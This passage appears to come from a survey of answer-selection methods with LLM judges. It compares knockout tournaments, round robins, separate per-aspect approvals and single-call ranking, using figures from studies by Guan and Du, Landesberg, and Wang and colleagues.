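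The full method was best on all four tasks, but a knockout tournament with a general question did worse than approving each answer separately on specific aspects. Asking specific questions therefore seems to matter at least as much as comparing answers.

The separate approvals were also a weak form of scoring. Five approve-or-reject verdicts give each solution a total from 0 to 5, so at least two of eight solutions must tie. Guan and Du broke ties for the top at random. They did not test finer scores or mean scores on the same five aspects, so it is unclear whether the comparisons themselves are worth the extra computation.

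Knockout tournaments save judge calls but can eliminate the best answer early. On the chess task, the judges chose the correct solution in 87.9% of matches against an incorrect one. If only one of eight solutions is correct, it must win three matches, which happens about 68% of the time if errors are independent (0.879³).

Guan and Du also ran a full round robin on this task and solved 75.7% of the problems, compared with 70.0% for the knockout. A single solution was right 57.3% of the time, and perfect selection would have reached 80.0%. The knockout therefore recovered about 56% of the possible gain over a single solution, and the round robin recovered about 81% but needed four times as many comparisons. Landesberg's round robin did worse than separate scores, so these results conflict on how well round robins work for selection.

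Ranking all the answers at once takes far fewer calls than comparing them in pairs. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank the six answers to each MT-Bench prompt in a single call, and it put 86.8% of the resulting pairs in the right order. Pairwise comparison got 87.3% right but would need 30 calls to compare every pair of six answers in both orders. The direct ranking favored answers near the start of the list slightly more than the team's other list-based methods did.
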